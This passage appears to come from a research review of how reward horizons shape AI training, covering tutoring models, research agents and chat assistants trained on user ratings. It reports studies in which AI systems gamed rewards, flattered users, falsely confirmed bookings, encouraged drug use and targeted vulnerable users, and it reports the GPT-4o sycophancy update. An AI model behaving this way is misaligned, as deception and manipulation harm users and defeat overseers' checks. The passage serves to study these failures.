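Macina and colleagues compared the trained tutors with the untrained models they started from. They cut each human tutoring dialogue at its middle teacher turn, asked the model for a reply, and used a separate scoring model to decide whether the reply was better than the human teacher's. The table shows how often the model's reply was judged better on two collections, MathDial and Eedi, and how often the tutor gave the solution in full simulated dialogues.

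| Model size (parameters) | MathDial wins, before and after training (%) | Eedi wins, before and after (%) | Handover, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30 → 78 | 39 → 72 | 17 → 31 |
| 9 billion | 38 → 82 | 57 → 78 | 23 → 25 |
| 14 billion | 70 → 71 | 66 → 67 | 98 → 32 |
| 27 billion | 82 → 89 | 84 → 82 | 9 → 9 |

The gains are large for the two smaller models and small or absent for the others. The 4-billion-parameter model's rise in handovers is misleading, because 70% of the untrained model's turns in those dialogues reached the student empty, and an empty message cannot reveal anything. Some of its improvement may come from learning to finish a reply. The human turns are also a modest standard, since Scarlatos and colleagues found that many in MathDial are short and just ask the student to try again.

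Like CollabLLM's main results, these comparisons are with base models, so they do not isolate the effect of the scoring horizon. An experiment that did would train the same tutor twice with the same kind of test, given after each reply in one run and at the end of the dialogue in the other. Nobody has published one. The win rate also scores a single reply, measuring how well it reads as teaching and not what the student could do later.

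### The same gain from telling and from teaching

Macina and colleagues also trained versions of the smallest model with one part of the method removed.

| Version (4 billion parameters) | Simulated gain | Handover (%) | MathDial wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 | 78 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61 | 65 |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13 | 65 |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47 | 56 |

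Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student's simulated gain was practically the same. The simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it built the answer itself or copied it, so training did not discourage the tutor from giving the answer away. These results come from one training run per version, and the version without hidden words often ran out of space before finishing a dialogue, so its low rate of giving away solutions is unreliable.

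A judge could apply most of the gates' rules to each reply using only the conversation so far, so per-question scoring could keep much of this protection against giving away the answer. Instructions can also produce much of the desired behavior. On TutorMoments, another set of tutoring scenarios, Macina and colleagues gave the untrained 27-billion-parameter model a prompt that stated the grading rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.90 for supportive guidance, 0.60 for pressing the student to reason rigorously and 0.81 for avoiding excess help. EDUARDO without that prompt scored 0.96, 0.44 and 0.76. The prompted model knew the criteria in advance, which gave it an advantage, but the result suggests that designers can specify many good teaching habits directly instead of relying on delayed rewards to find them.

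Delayed rewards are more useful for habits that no one thought to specify. EDUARDO's reward has no term for asking students to justify their reasoning, yet in the largest model these requests rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. Some of this shift follows from the ban on handovers, which leaves the tutor fewer moves to choose from. But the ban alone does not explain why requests for justification more than doubled, since hints and analogies were also allowed. These requests make the student write down reasoning that is still visible when the tutor's messages are gone.

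### Support fading disappears

A human tutor gradually reduces help as a student improves and eventually sets work for her to do alone. Education researchers call this support fading. In EDUARDO's largest model, the share of moves that set independent work fell to 0.0%. Macina and colleagues attribute this to each dialogue covering a single problem, whereas the benefits of fading appear over several. The test follows the dialogue immediately, so a tutor that uses a turn to set independent work loses a chance to draw out more reasoning and gets no credit if the student is more independent next week.

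The explanation is plausible, and the gates don't account for the missing fading, since setting independent work gives nothing away. But nobody has tested the explanation by training the same tutor on sessions with several problems to see whether fading returns. If it is right, ending credit at the session boundary also harms capability, because a reward for the whole dialogue gives no credit for help that benefits the student only after the session. EDUARDO's tutor learned to let the student do the reasoning within a problem, but not to make itself unnecessary. CollabLLM's shorter window would also give no credit for help that takes more than a few turns to have an effect.

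A single-problem session may also miss the harm that Liu and colleagues measured. They counted how often people skipped problems as well as how often they solved them, because giving up early can affect everything a student learns afterwards. In the trial with 11 practice problems, people who mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the control group. EDUARDO's simulated student cannot start skipping problems, because it attempts every test problem 16 times.

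### A starting level the tutor cannot lower

Rewarding a tutor for the student's improvement, rather than for the final score, gives it an incentive to lower the student's score on the first test. Suppose the baseline test came after the tutor's opening messages, and the tutor used them to confuse the student, who then succeeded on 1 of 16 attempts instead of 4. If the student still reached 10 of 16 at the end, the normalised gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, although the student had learned nothing extra.

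EDUARDO rules this out by measuring the student before the dialogue starts and storing the result as p_pre. The tutor cannot change p_pre, so it can only improve p_post. EDUARDO also fixes the test problem in advance, so the tutor cannot set the task that decides its score, as Scarlatos and colleagues allowed. The simulated student has no memory between dialogues, so one session cannot make the next student easier or harder to teach.

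These safeguards limit the tutor's influence over how its success is measured, but leave it free to change what the student knows, which is the purpose of teaching. Tutors can still find poor ways to raise p_post, as some did by making students repeat answers, so the gates are still necessary.

### When the student comes back

A real student remembers earlier sessions, so her starting level on Thursday depends partly on what the tutor did on Monday. The tutor can therefore affect her score on a test given before Thursday's session. If the credit for each session depends only on the student's gain during that session, the tutor has no incentive to lower Thursday's starting level or to make Monday's lesson last.

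Adding up the gains from all sessions makes this worse. In raw percentage points, the total is

(last post-test − first pre-test) + everything forgotten between sessions.

Suppose a student's score rises from 25% to 75% in a session on Monday, drops to 50% by Thursday and returns to 75% in a second session. The gains from the two sessions add up to 75 points, but she has improved by only 50. The other 25 points are for material she forgot and learned again. A tutor trained on this total would score higher by cramming than by teaching something that stays learned. Normalised gains also reward splitting the same progress into more sessions. Going from 20% to 80% in one session earns 0.75, but stopping at 60% on the way earns 0.5 for each of two sessions, a total of 1.

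Designers can avoid both problems by testing the student once before the course and once at the end, and crediting the tutor with the difference. Support fading would then have time to show its benefits. But the horizon would be much longer, and during it the tutor could also influence which topics the student studies and how hard she tries. She might learn from the tutor that a pretest doesn't matter and put little effort into the next one, so the baseline test should come before she meets the tutor. Someone other than the tutor should set the final exam.

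The measurement would also be much noisier than in simulation, because a simulated student can attempt the same problem 16 times without learning from it and a real one cannot. If a student's true chance of success is 62.5%, the average of 16 independent attempts has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, while a single attempt has one of about 48. Designers would need many problems or many students to learn whether a tutor helped. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same trade-off between frequent rewards, which are easy to learn from but also easy to game, and delayed rewards, which are closer to learning but noisy. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated student whose mastery of each skill changes during a dialogue. If that mastery carried over from one dialogue to the next, designers could study fading and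 forgetting before involving real students, though only as accurately as the simulation reproduces them.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a five-month high-school deployment of a language-model tutor alongside a separate system, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose what each student should practise next. Students whose practice adapted to them did better on the final exam, which they took without assistance, than students who followed a fixed sequence. Good results on the practice problems would be weak evidence of learning, because the system could raise them by choosing easier problems. The unassisted exam is a more trustworthy measure.

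## Research help that runs over many steps

Per-question scoring allows long research, because the dozens of searches a research agent may need before it can answer a question all belong to that question. The rule only stops credit from passing between separate questions, but a long inquiry usually contains many of them.

### Steps within a question, questions within an inquiry

Suppose a doctor spends a month studying a drug with an AI agent's help. She first asks which trials have tested it. The agent runs thirty searches, removes duplicates, checks two trial registries and writes a list. Under per-question scoring, the score for that list can reward all thirty searches, including a dull early one that led to a registry. But once she has read the list and asks something new, such as whether the drug works better at higher doses, the score for the second answer is not allowed to add credit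 to the first.

She makes no decisions during the thirty searches, so the agent cannot gain by influencing her next question. Between the two questions she does decide something, and the list may affect her decision. Per-question scoring therefore removes credit for three kinds of help:

- **Groundwork.** While compiling the list, the agent could also record the dose used in each trial. That would improve the second answer, but it takes time and makes the first answer longer.
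- **Corrections.** While answering her ninth question, the agent may discover that its third answer left out a trial. If the ninth answer depends on that trial, the present score rewards the correction. Otherwise the correction only takes up space, and any benefit comes in later answers.
- **Order of inquiry.** The agent may see that a safety problem could make the dose question pointless. Suggesting that she look at safety first could save her weeks, but the agent gets no credit for the time saved.

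The last kind is the hardest to distinguish from steering, because both work by changing what she asks next. As with tutoring, designers can count help they foresee in the current answer's score, for example by rewarding lists that include doses or answers that admit earlier errors.

### What happens as tasks get longer

Designers can spread credit over any number of steps within a single question. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how far that attempt's final score was above or below the group's average.

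In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with their method, BEACON, which divides a task at milestones. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, picking up or heating an object might count as a milestone. Each step that leads to a milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for every step it is away from the milestone. BEACON then compares the step only with steps from attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the ordinary credit for the whole task.

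The table shows success rates for two model sizes. Short tasks need at most four moves, medium tasks five to seven, and long tasks more than seven.

| Model and training | Short (%) | Medium (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 76.7 | 73.9 | 53.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON | 96.8 | 87.0 | 92.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 84.1 | 79.7 | 64.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, BEACON | 95.1 | 94.9 | 90.0 |

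For the larger model, BEACON's relative advantage over GRPO grew with task length, from 13% on short tasks to 19% on medium ones and 39% on long ones. For the smaller model, it was 26% on short tasks, 18% on medium ones and 74% on long ones. Task length may not explain the larger advantage on long tasks. For every method, the result on long tasks is identical to the result on one type of chore, which involves finding two objects, and something else about that chore may make milestones especially useful. The evidence is also limited because each evaluation covered only 128 samples and all the training used one random seed.

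BEACON still needed credit for the whole task. Without it, the smaller model's average success in ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, because the agent learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. In WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request, removing this credit reduced success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, still better than GRPO's 56.8%. Wang and colleagues say the drop was smaller because milestones in WebShop are more closely tied to final success.

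Research seldom has milestones as clear as those in ALFWorld, such as heating a potato. Finding a relevant paper looks like progress, but the agent may learn much later that the paper's data are unusable. When Wang and colleagues placed the milestone boundaries at random, BEACON's success rate in ALFWorld was 74.2%, barely above GRPO's 72.8%, so most of the benefit came from placing the boundaries at real milestones.

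### Why one late reward is noisy

Suppose an agent takes a good first step and then has a 95% chance of getting each later step right. If any mistake ruins the task, it succeeds 77% of the time with five steps left, but only 36% of the time with twenty. On the longer task, the good first step is usually penalized for a later mistake. It still does better on average than a bad step, but the agent needs more attempts to learn that. Scoring over a longer horizon captures more of a step's real benefits but also more of the accidents that follow it, so it does not always produce a more capable system.

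Wang and colleagues measured this in GRPO. They looked at actions the agent had taken in the same situation in several attempts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and GRPO gave them the same zero reward as attempts that had achieved nothing.

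More attempts will not always solve the problem, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*. They divide an agent's attempts at a question into those that found a passage containing the answer and those that did not. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, the total credit that GRPO gives to the attempts that found the passage is

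n × p × (1 − p) × Δ / σ

where n is the number of attempts, p is the share that found the passage, Δ is how much more often those attempts were correct than the others, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

An agent might find the passage in five of ten attempts. If it answers correctly in four of those five, but in only one of the other five, Δ is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, so the total credit is 3. If it can also guess correctly from memory in four of the other five, Δ and the total credit are both 0. Finding the evidence then gets no credit, and making more attempts in the same proportions doesn't change that.

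Liu and colleagues saw the effect in Search-R1, a widely used method that trains search agents by rewarding the final answer. Training made a small model more accurate on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts, but the share of its correct answers supported by the retrieved documents fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Their remedy adjusts the credit for each part of an attempt by at most 10%. For example, a search that found the evidence is penalized less if the agent then answered wrongly. Average accuracy over seven sets of questions rose from 37.4% to 43.1% for the small model and from 46.3% to 52.6% for a larger one. The horizon stayed the same, so these gains came from dividing the credit better.

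### Final rewards compared with turn-level rewards

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in at most four turns. One version received a reward only for the final answer. Another also received a reward after every turn, when a judge model checked whether the search had found useful information and subtracted points for each search used. They also tried both kinds of reward in a procedure that trained on each turn of an attempt as an independent example.

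| Reward | Trained on whole attempts: correct answers (%) | Trained on separate turns: correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.2 | 33.5 |
| Every turn and final answer | 44.7 | 29.3 |

Adding turn-level rewards to training on whole attempts raised accuracy by 1.5 points. The extra rewards gave the agent more information about where an attempt had gone well, and an early search could still earn credit from everything that followed. Training on separate turns with turn-level rewards reduced accuracy by 15.4 points. Wei and colleagues report that agents trained this way often earned high rewards for individual turns but low ones for the final answer. Some of the loss must have another cause, because accuracy also fell by 9.7 points when agents were trained on separate turns with the final reward.

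A second experiment shows the effect of timing more clearly. It used Sokoban, a puzzle that one wrong push can make unsolvable. Agents that received rewards turn by turn solved 65.6% of puzzles, while agents that received the same kinds of reward all at the end solved 50.8%.

Other comparisons of search agents are less favourable to turn-level rewards. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared Search-R1's final reward with three methods that credit steps separately. With the same training questions and a limit of four searches, the final reward did best in three of five combinations of model and search format. One of the other methods rewarded every search that raised the model's probability of the right answer. Agents trained that way averaged three searches per question, and 40% of the documents they retrieved were repeats, compared with two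 searches and 4% repeats for agents trained with the final reward.

Raising the limit from 4 searches to 32 made three of the four methods about 5% worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unstable training over long sequences and note that eight searches are almost always enough for these questions. So the larger limit had little chance to help. They also found that more than a third of the training questions had no supporting documents in the collection the agents searched, so correct guesses earned rewards. Adding the missing documents improved results by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did.

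*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), also warns that step-level rewards can lead to severe reward hacking during training. But *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) found that turn-level rewards helped when training several cooperating search agents. Replacing them with one shared final reward reduced performance by 3.9% on questions that need one fact and by 15.2% on questions that need several. The benefit of turn-level rewards seems to depend on how many steps share the final reward and on whether the turn-level scores measure real progress.

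### Credit from one task to the next

All of these experiments concern steps within one question, so the methods that did best could all be used with per-question scoring. No study has yet measured what happens when a research assistant earns credit across one person's successive questions. Conversational search systems usually don't address this. For example, *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each answer against a reference answer for the current question. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training agents with simulated users, could be used to compare the two approaches because it can add discounted later rewards to the credit for each turn.

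The closest measurements come from agents that work through related tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on pairs of similar tasks in a simulation of everyday apps. The agent could save code from the first task and reuse it in the second. If it succeeded at both tasks and reused its code, it earned an extra point for the first task. When tested on groups of three similar tasks, the agent completed all three in 60.7% of groups, compared with 55.4% when training rewarded only task outcomes. Success on individual tasks rose from 69.8% to 72.0%.

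These gains roughly estimate the value of groundwork when tasks are very similar. They may overstate the value of credit across tasks, because the second task also offered an extra point for reusing the code, and that reward does not require a longer horizon.

*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that solves a task, then rewrites a page of notes for the next one. The solution earns credit only for the present task, as under per-question scoring, but the notes earn credit from later tasks. In a sequence of three tasks, the first page of notes earns 0.6 times the reward of the second task plus 0.36 times the reward of the third. Removing the notes lowered the training score in ALFWorld by about three points. The experiment did not include notes trained without later credit, so it shows that notes help but not how much of the benefit depends on that credit.

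Both studies used tasks chosen in advance, which the agent could not change. A real researcher chooses her next question after reading the last answer, and if she also reads the agent's notes, the agent could steer her through them as easily as through its answers. The experiments therefore measured the gains from groundwork in a setting without the risk of steering, which per-question scoring is meant to remove.

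Research on memory suggests a way to reward groundwork without that risk. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) explains why later questions are a poor test of an agent's notes. A long conversation may contain hundreds of useful facts but prompt only a few questions, so most notes get no feedback. If an answer is wrong, the agent may have left out the fact or recorded it badly, or the system may have failed to retrieve a good note. *MemBuilder* (2026) instead tests the notes after each session with questions prepared beforehand. The agent can earn credit for useful notes immediately, and the person's later questions don't affect the score. But the prepared questions have to resemble what she will need, which is hard to predict when the direction of her research depends on what she finds.

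### When one question covers days of work

As agents become more capable, people can give them larger pieces of work at once. If the doctor asks forty questions over a month, she has thirty-nine chances to change direction, and the agent never gets credit for influencing what she does with them. She could instead ask for a complete assessment of the drug, which the agent would work on for several days and which would be scored as a single question. The agent would then get full credit for laying groundwork, correcting its mistakes and choosing the order of inquiry. This recovers much of the lost capability without changing the scoring rule.

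The incentive to control the questioner can also return. Suppose the agent sends her a progress report on the second day that makes the comparison of doses sound hopeless, and she agrees to drop it. The remaining work is easier, so the finished assessment may score higher. Under per-question scoring, that higher score also counts toward the progress report, because the report and the assessment belong to the same question. If the comparison had been a separate question, the agent would have gained nothing by talking her out of it.

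An agent that does not contact her until it finishes has no such opportunity. But it makes decisions that she would have made, and training favours whichever plan scores highest at the end, even if it hides weak evidence from her. She also has to judge several days of work at once, whereas Armstrong and O'Rorke recommended questions with small parts that someone can check one by one.

Designers could again divide the work into smaller units and score each one separately. The household and search experiments suggest that this can greatly reduce capability, while the shopping experiment suggests a smaller loss. How small the units can be depends on whether an overseer can recognise a useful step before its results are known. If the units stay large, the agent does more of its planning and has more contact with the questioner before the score is final, so scoring each question separately protects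 her less.

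## Assistants scored on the user's rating of each answer

Scoring each answer separately removes the assistant's gain from influencing later questions. In many chat products, however, the user supplies each score by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down after reading the reply. Her rating depends on what she believes at that moment, which the reply has just influenced. The assistant can therefore still gain by misleading her or by sycophancy (flattering her and agreeing with her), provided the effect comes before she rates.

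### Four settings with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with earlier safety training, on ratings from simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chat model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

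| Setting | Replies | What the user wants | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Approval of a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking | 2 | A ticket, though the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 2 | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |

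The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the assistant could not earn credit from a later one. It still learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. Scoring each reply only on its own rating therefore does not protect the person who gives the rating. In the two-reply settings, Williams and colleagues averaged the two ratings and credited both replies with the result, which is the smallest possible case of cumulative scoring.

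The manipulation in the advice setting depended on the user's rating of the second reply. For example, a user might ask whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. After the assistant's first reply, the simulation decided whether she played. If she did, she reported a good experience and tended to rate the second reply more highly. That rating also counted towards the first reply's score, so the assistant gained by persuading her to play. Scoring each reply only on its own rating would have removed this gain.

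The user could not see the tool's error message, so falsely confirming a booking raised that reply's rating. The gain did not depend on a second reply, so per-question scoring would also have rewarded the lie.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Every user in these runs rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Some users wanted approval of their habit, and notes in the assistant's memory described them as gullible or dependent on the assistant. The others wanted to be told to stop, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the assistant learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

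A hypothetical example shows why training finds this policy. Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users rate encouragement 9 and a warning 3, while everyone else does the reverse. Warning everyone gets an average rating of 8.88, and encouraging everyone gets 3.12. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and warning everyone else gets 9, so training favours that policy. A developer could easily miss the gain, which is only 0.12 over warning everyone.

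One example involved a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. The assistant told him he needed the drug when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, but advised against taking it when they described him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family.

In another run, the vulnerable users' notes did not mention gullibility and differed from the others' only in showing a preference for red over blue. The assistant learned to use that cue even faster. Removing descriptions of vulnerability is therefore not enough to prevent targeting, because the assistant can learn to use anything else that predicts a user's ratings.

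A second reply also helped the assistant recognise vulnerable users when it had no notes. When their opening messages held only faint clues, it struggled to tell them from other users in one reply but managed with two. When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. The experiment does not show whether the assistant needed shared credit across replies to do this. It could have learned from the user's response to its first reply and exploited that in the second, earning credit for the second alone. Shared credit would matter if the assistant accepted a lower rating on its first reply to draw the user out.

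Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, because the assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about tickets, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is a less obvious form of influence.

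Prompts told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiment shows the effect of training on exploitable ratings but not how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They therefore could not measure how much more harm longer conversations might cause.

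### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

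The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The same release included changes involving memory and fresher data, so OpenAI's account cannot show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

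User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore judged the results of training partly by a signal similar to one it had used to train the model.

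OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could mean asking a user later whether an answer had served her well. It could also mean crediting an answer with her satisfaction in many later conversations, which would reward the assistant for changing what she expects and asks for.

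### Later evidence from real ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used the heart reactions that people left on individual chatbot replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so they trained a model to predict hearts and used its prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward produced 9.7% more hearts than a weight of zero, and a weight of 0.3 produced 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at the higher one.

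When training put too much weight on users' heart reactions, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It probably learned to say goodbye because users often left hearts when ending a conversation warmly. Per-question scoring does not prevent this, because it does not penalize the model for saying goodbye while the user still has questions.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would come back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in days 8 to 14. A score for one reply can therefore serve as a proxy for a company's longer-term aim of having users return, even though training gives the reply no credit for later visits.

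Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations on Claude.ai that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among severe cases, potential to distort beliefs was the most common type, found in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. In separate data from users who had left ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher ratings than average. Ratings were well below average, however, when users had already acted on the assistant's scripts or value judgements.

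This pattern suggests that people judge such help less favourably once they know its consequences. But the ratings covered whole conversations and came from people who chose to give them. Sharma and colleagues also did not follow the same users from one rating to the next. Regret is also an unreliable signal. In about 50 cases, people seemed to have acted on false beliefs that the assistant had supported, and most still held those beliefs. If asked again later, they might have given another good rating.

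Sycophancy can also arise before a company uses any ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through fully open training pipelines and attributes most of it to pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and to supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate selected responses. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objected was largely absent after pre-training alone, but every version with further training showed it.

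The two studies differ on the role of pre-training, perhaps because sycophancy covers several behaviours, but both are compatible with a large role for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning does have a large role, changing how an assistant earns credit from ratings would leave some sycophancy in place. It would still matter if later training on ratings strengthened that sycophancy, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

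### Rating an answer after its consequences

*Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for users' well-being, argues that affirming replies tend to do well in short-horizon evaluations. One remedy is to rate the same answer later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate what a user does with an assistant's advice and how it turns out, and show the evaluator this simulation before the evaluator rates the conversation.

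The method starts from the user's utility, U, which adds up the value to her of what happens after the conversation, with a discount for later events. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating it:

- The foresight value is the expected U according to what the user, or another evaluator, believes after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the expected U according to a separate model of the world.

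The assistant's words can change what the user decides to do, whether the assistant is scored on the foresight value or the hindsight value. They can also inflate the foresight value by making her expect her decision to turn out better. For the hindsight value, designers can leave the conversation out of the world model's input so that the assistant's claims cannot make the predicted outcome look better.

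Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and a chatbot falsely tells her that a certain set is 8K. She is 90% sure this is true. If a suitable set is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A world model with the correct product data gives a value of −1. If the chatbot tells the truth and she buys nothing, both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth in an immediate rating based on her expectations, but lower in a rating made in hindsight.

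Hindsight also has to extend far enough to include the important consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that, when comparing two assistants, ignoring everything after N steps changes the estimated difference in utility by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst reward possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. Here the discount factor applies to events in the user's life, not to the scores of later answers.

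### The marketplace experiment

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS in a simulated shop. Each customer chose among three products. She required one feature and, in some cases, also preferred low prices. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer had to ask about the features. Buying nothing gave a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature gave −1. Buying a product with the feature gave a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one earned 1 and buying the more expensive one earned about 0.77.

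The assistant was Llama-2-7B, trained either with PPO, which learns from new replies scored during training, or with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its decisions and chose the service it preferred. For immediate feedback, the customer judged the service without seeing the consequences, while with partial hindsight it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. Satisfaction in the table runs from −1 to 1.

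| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback raised user satisfaction but lowered true utility. Training with hindsight raised both, although satisfaction ended much lower than with immediate feedback. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its data did not specify the resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight directed her to the cheapest television known to have 8K, which cost $1,438.

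The world model did not have to be very accurate. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, PPO training still produced a true utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulation do not depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so training does not reward the assistant for causing them.

They also tested the method with 200 people, who shopped for products with assigned requirements. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their product was suitable. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product.

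| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more useful assistant. However, the study took about five minutes and the second rating came soon after the first, so the results show the effect of learning one important fact about a purchase, not of living with advice for months.

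An assistant like this can be scored one question at a time without losing the benefits of honest but disappointing answers. Scoring in hindsight credited those answers for the better purchases they led to, but not for anything the assistant said in later conversations. A clarifying question is different because it becomes useful only after a later answer.

Ratings given in hindsight can correct only the problems that the rater has discovered by then. In another conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a suitable model at $950 and did not mention another suitable model at $770. The dishwasher she bought met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested full hindsight, in which the evaluator sees all the relevant information, but a real customer may never learn about a product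 the chatbot left out.

### The dispute over outcomes

Liang and colleagues argue that using later evidence removes the reward for raising false hopes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that scores based on outcomes can create a different problem. Their training method, also called MONA, scores each step separately and includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, which the overseer must make without seeing what the step leads to.

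The concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want. An early step may look harmless and pay off only once the plan is complete. A score based on the outcome can reward that step even if nobody understands why it worked. In one of the paper's experiments, letting a frozen model finish the task and basing approval on its result brought this reward hacking back.

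RLHS has a similar structure, because a simulated customer completes the task by acting on the assistant's advice. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if a person finishes the task in a simulator, an agent can gain by nudging her toward the remaining steps of a reward hack. In the shop, the assistant might steer customers toward products whose faults the simulation leaves out. Keeping the conversation out of the world model would not prevent this, because the assistant would be influencing the purchase rather than the forecast.

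MONA has the opposite weakness. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot stop an assistant from choosing a single flattering reply over a truthful one. They also prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by making a human rater expect a good result. Liang and colleagues describe the same problem with foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval independent of outcomes and counter sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers tools to judge individual answers.

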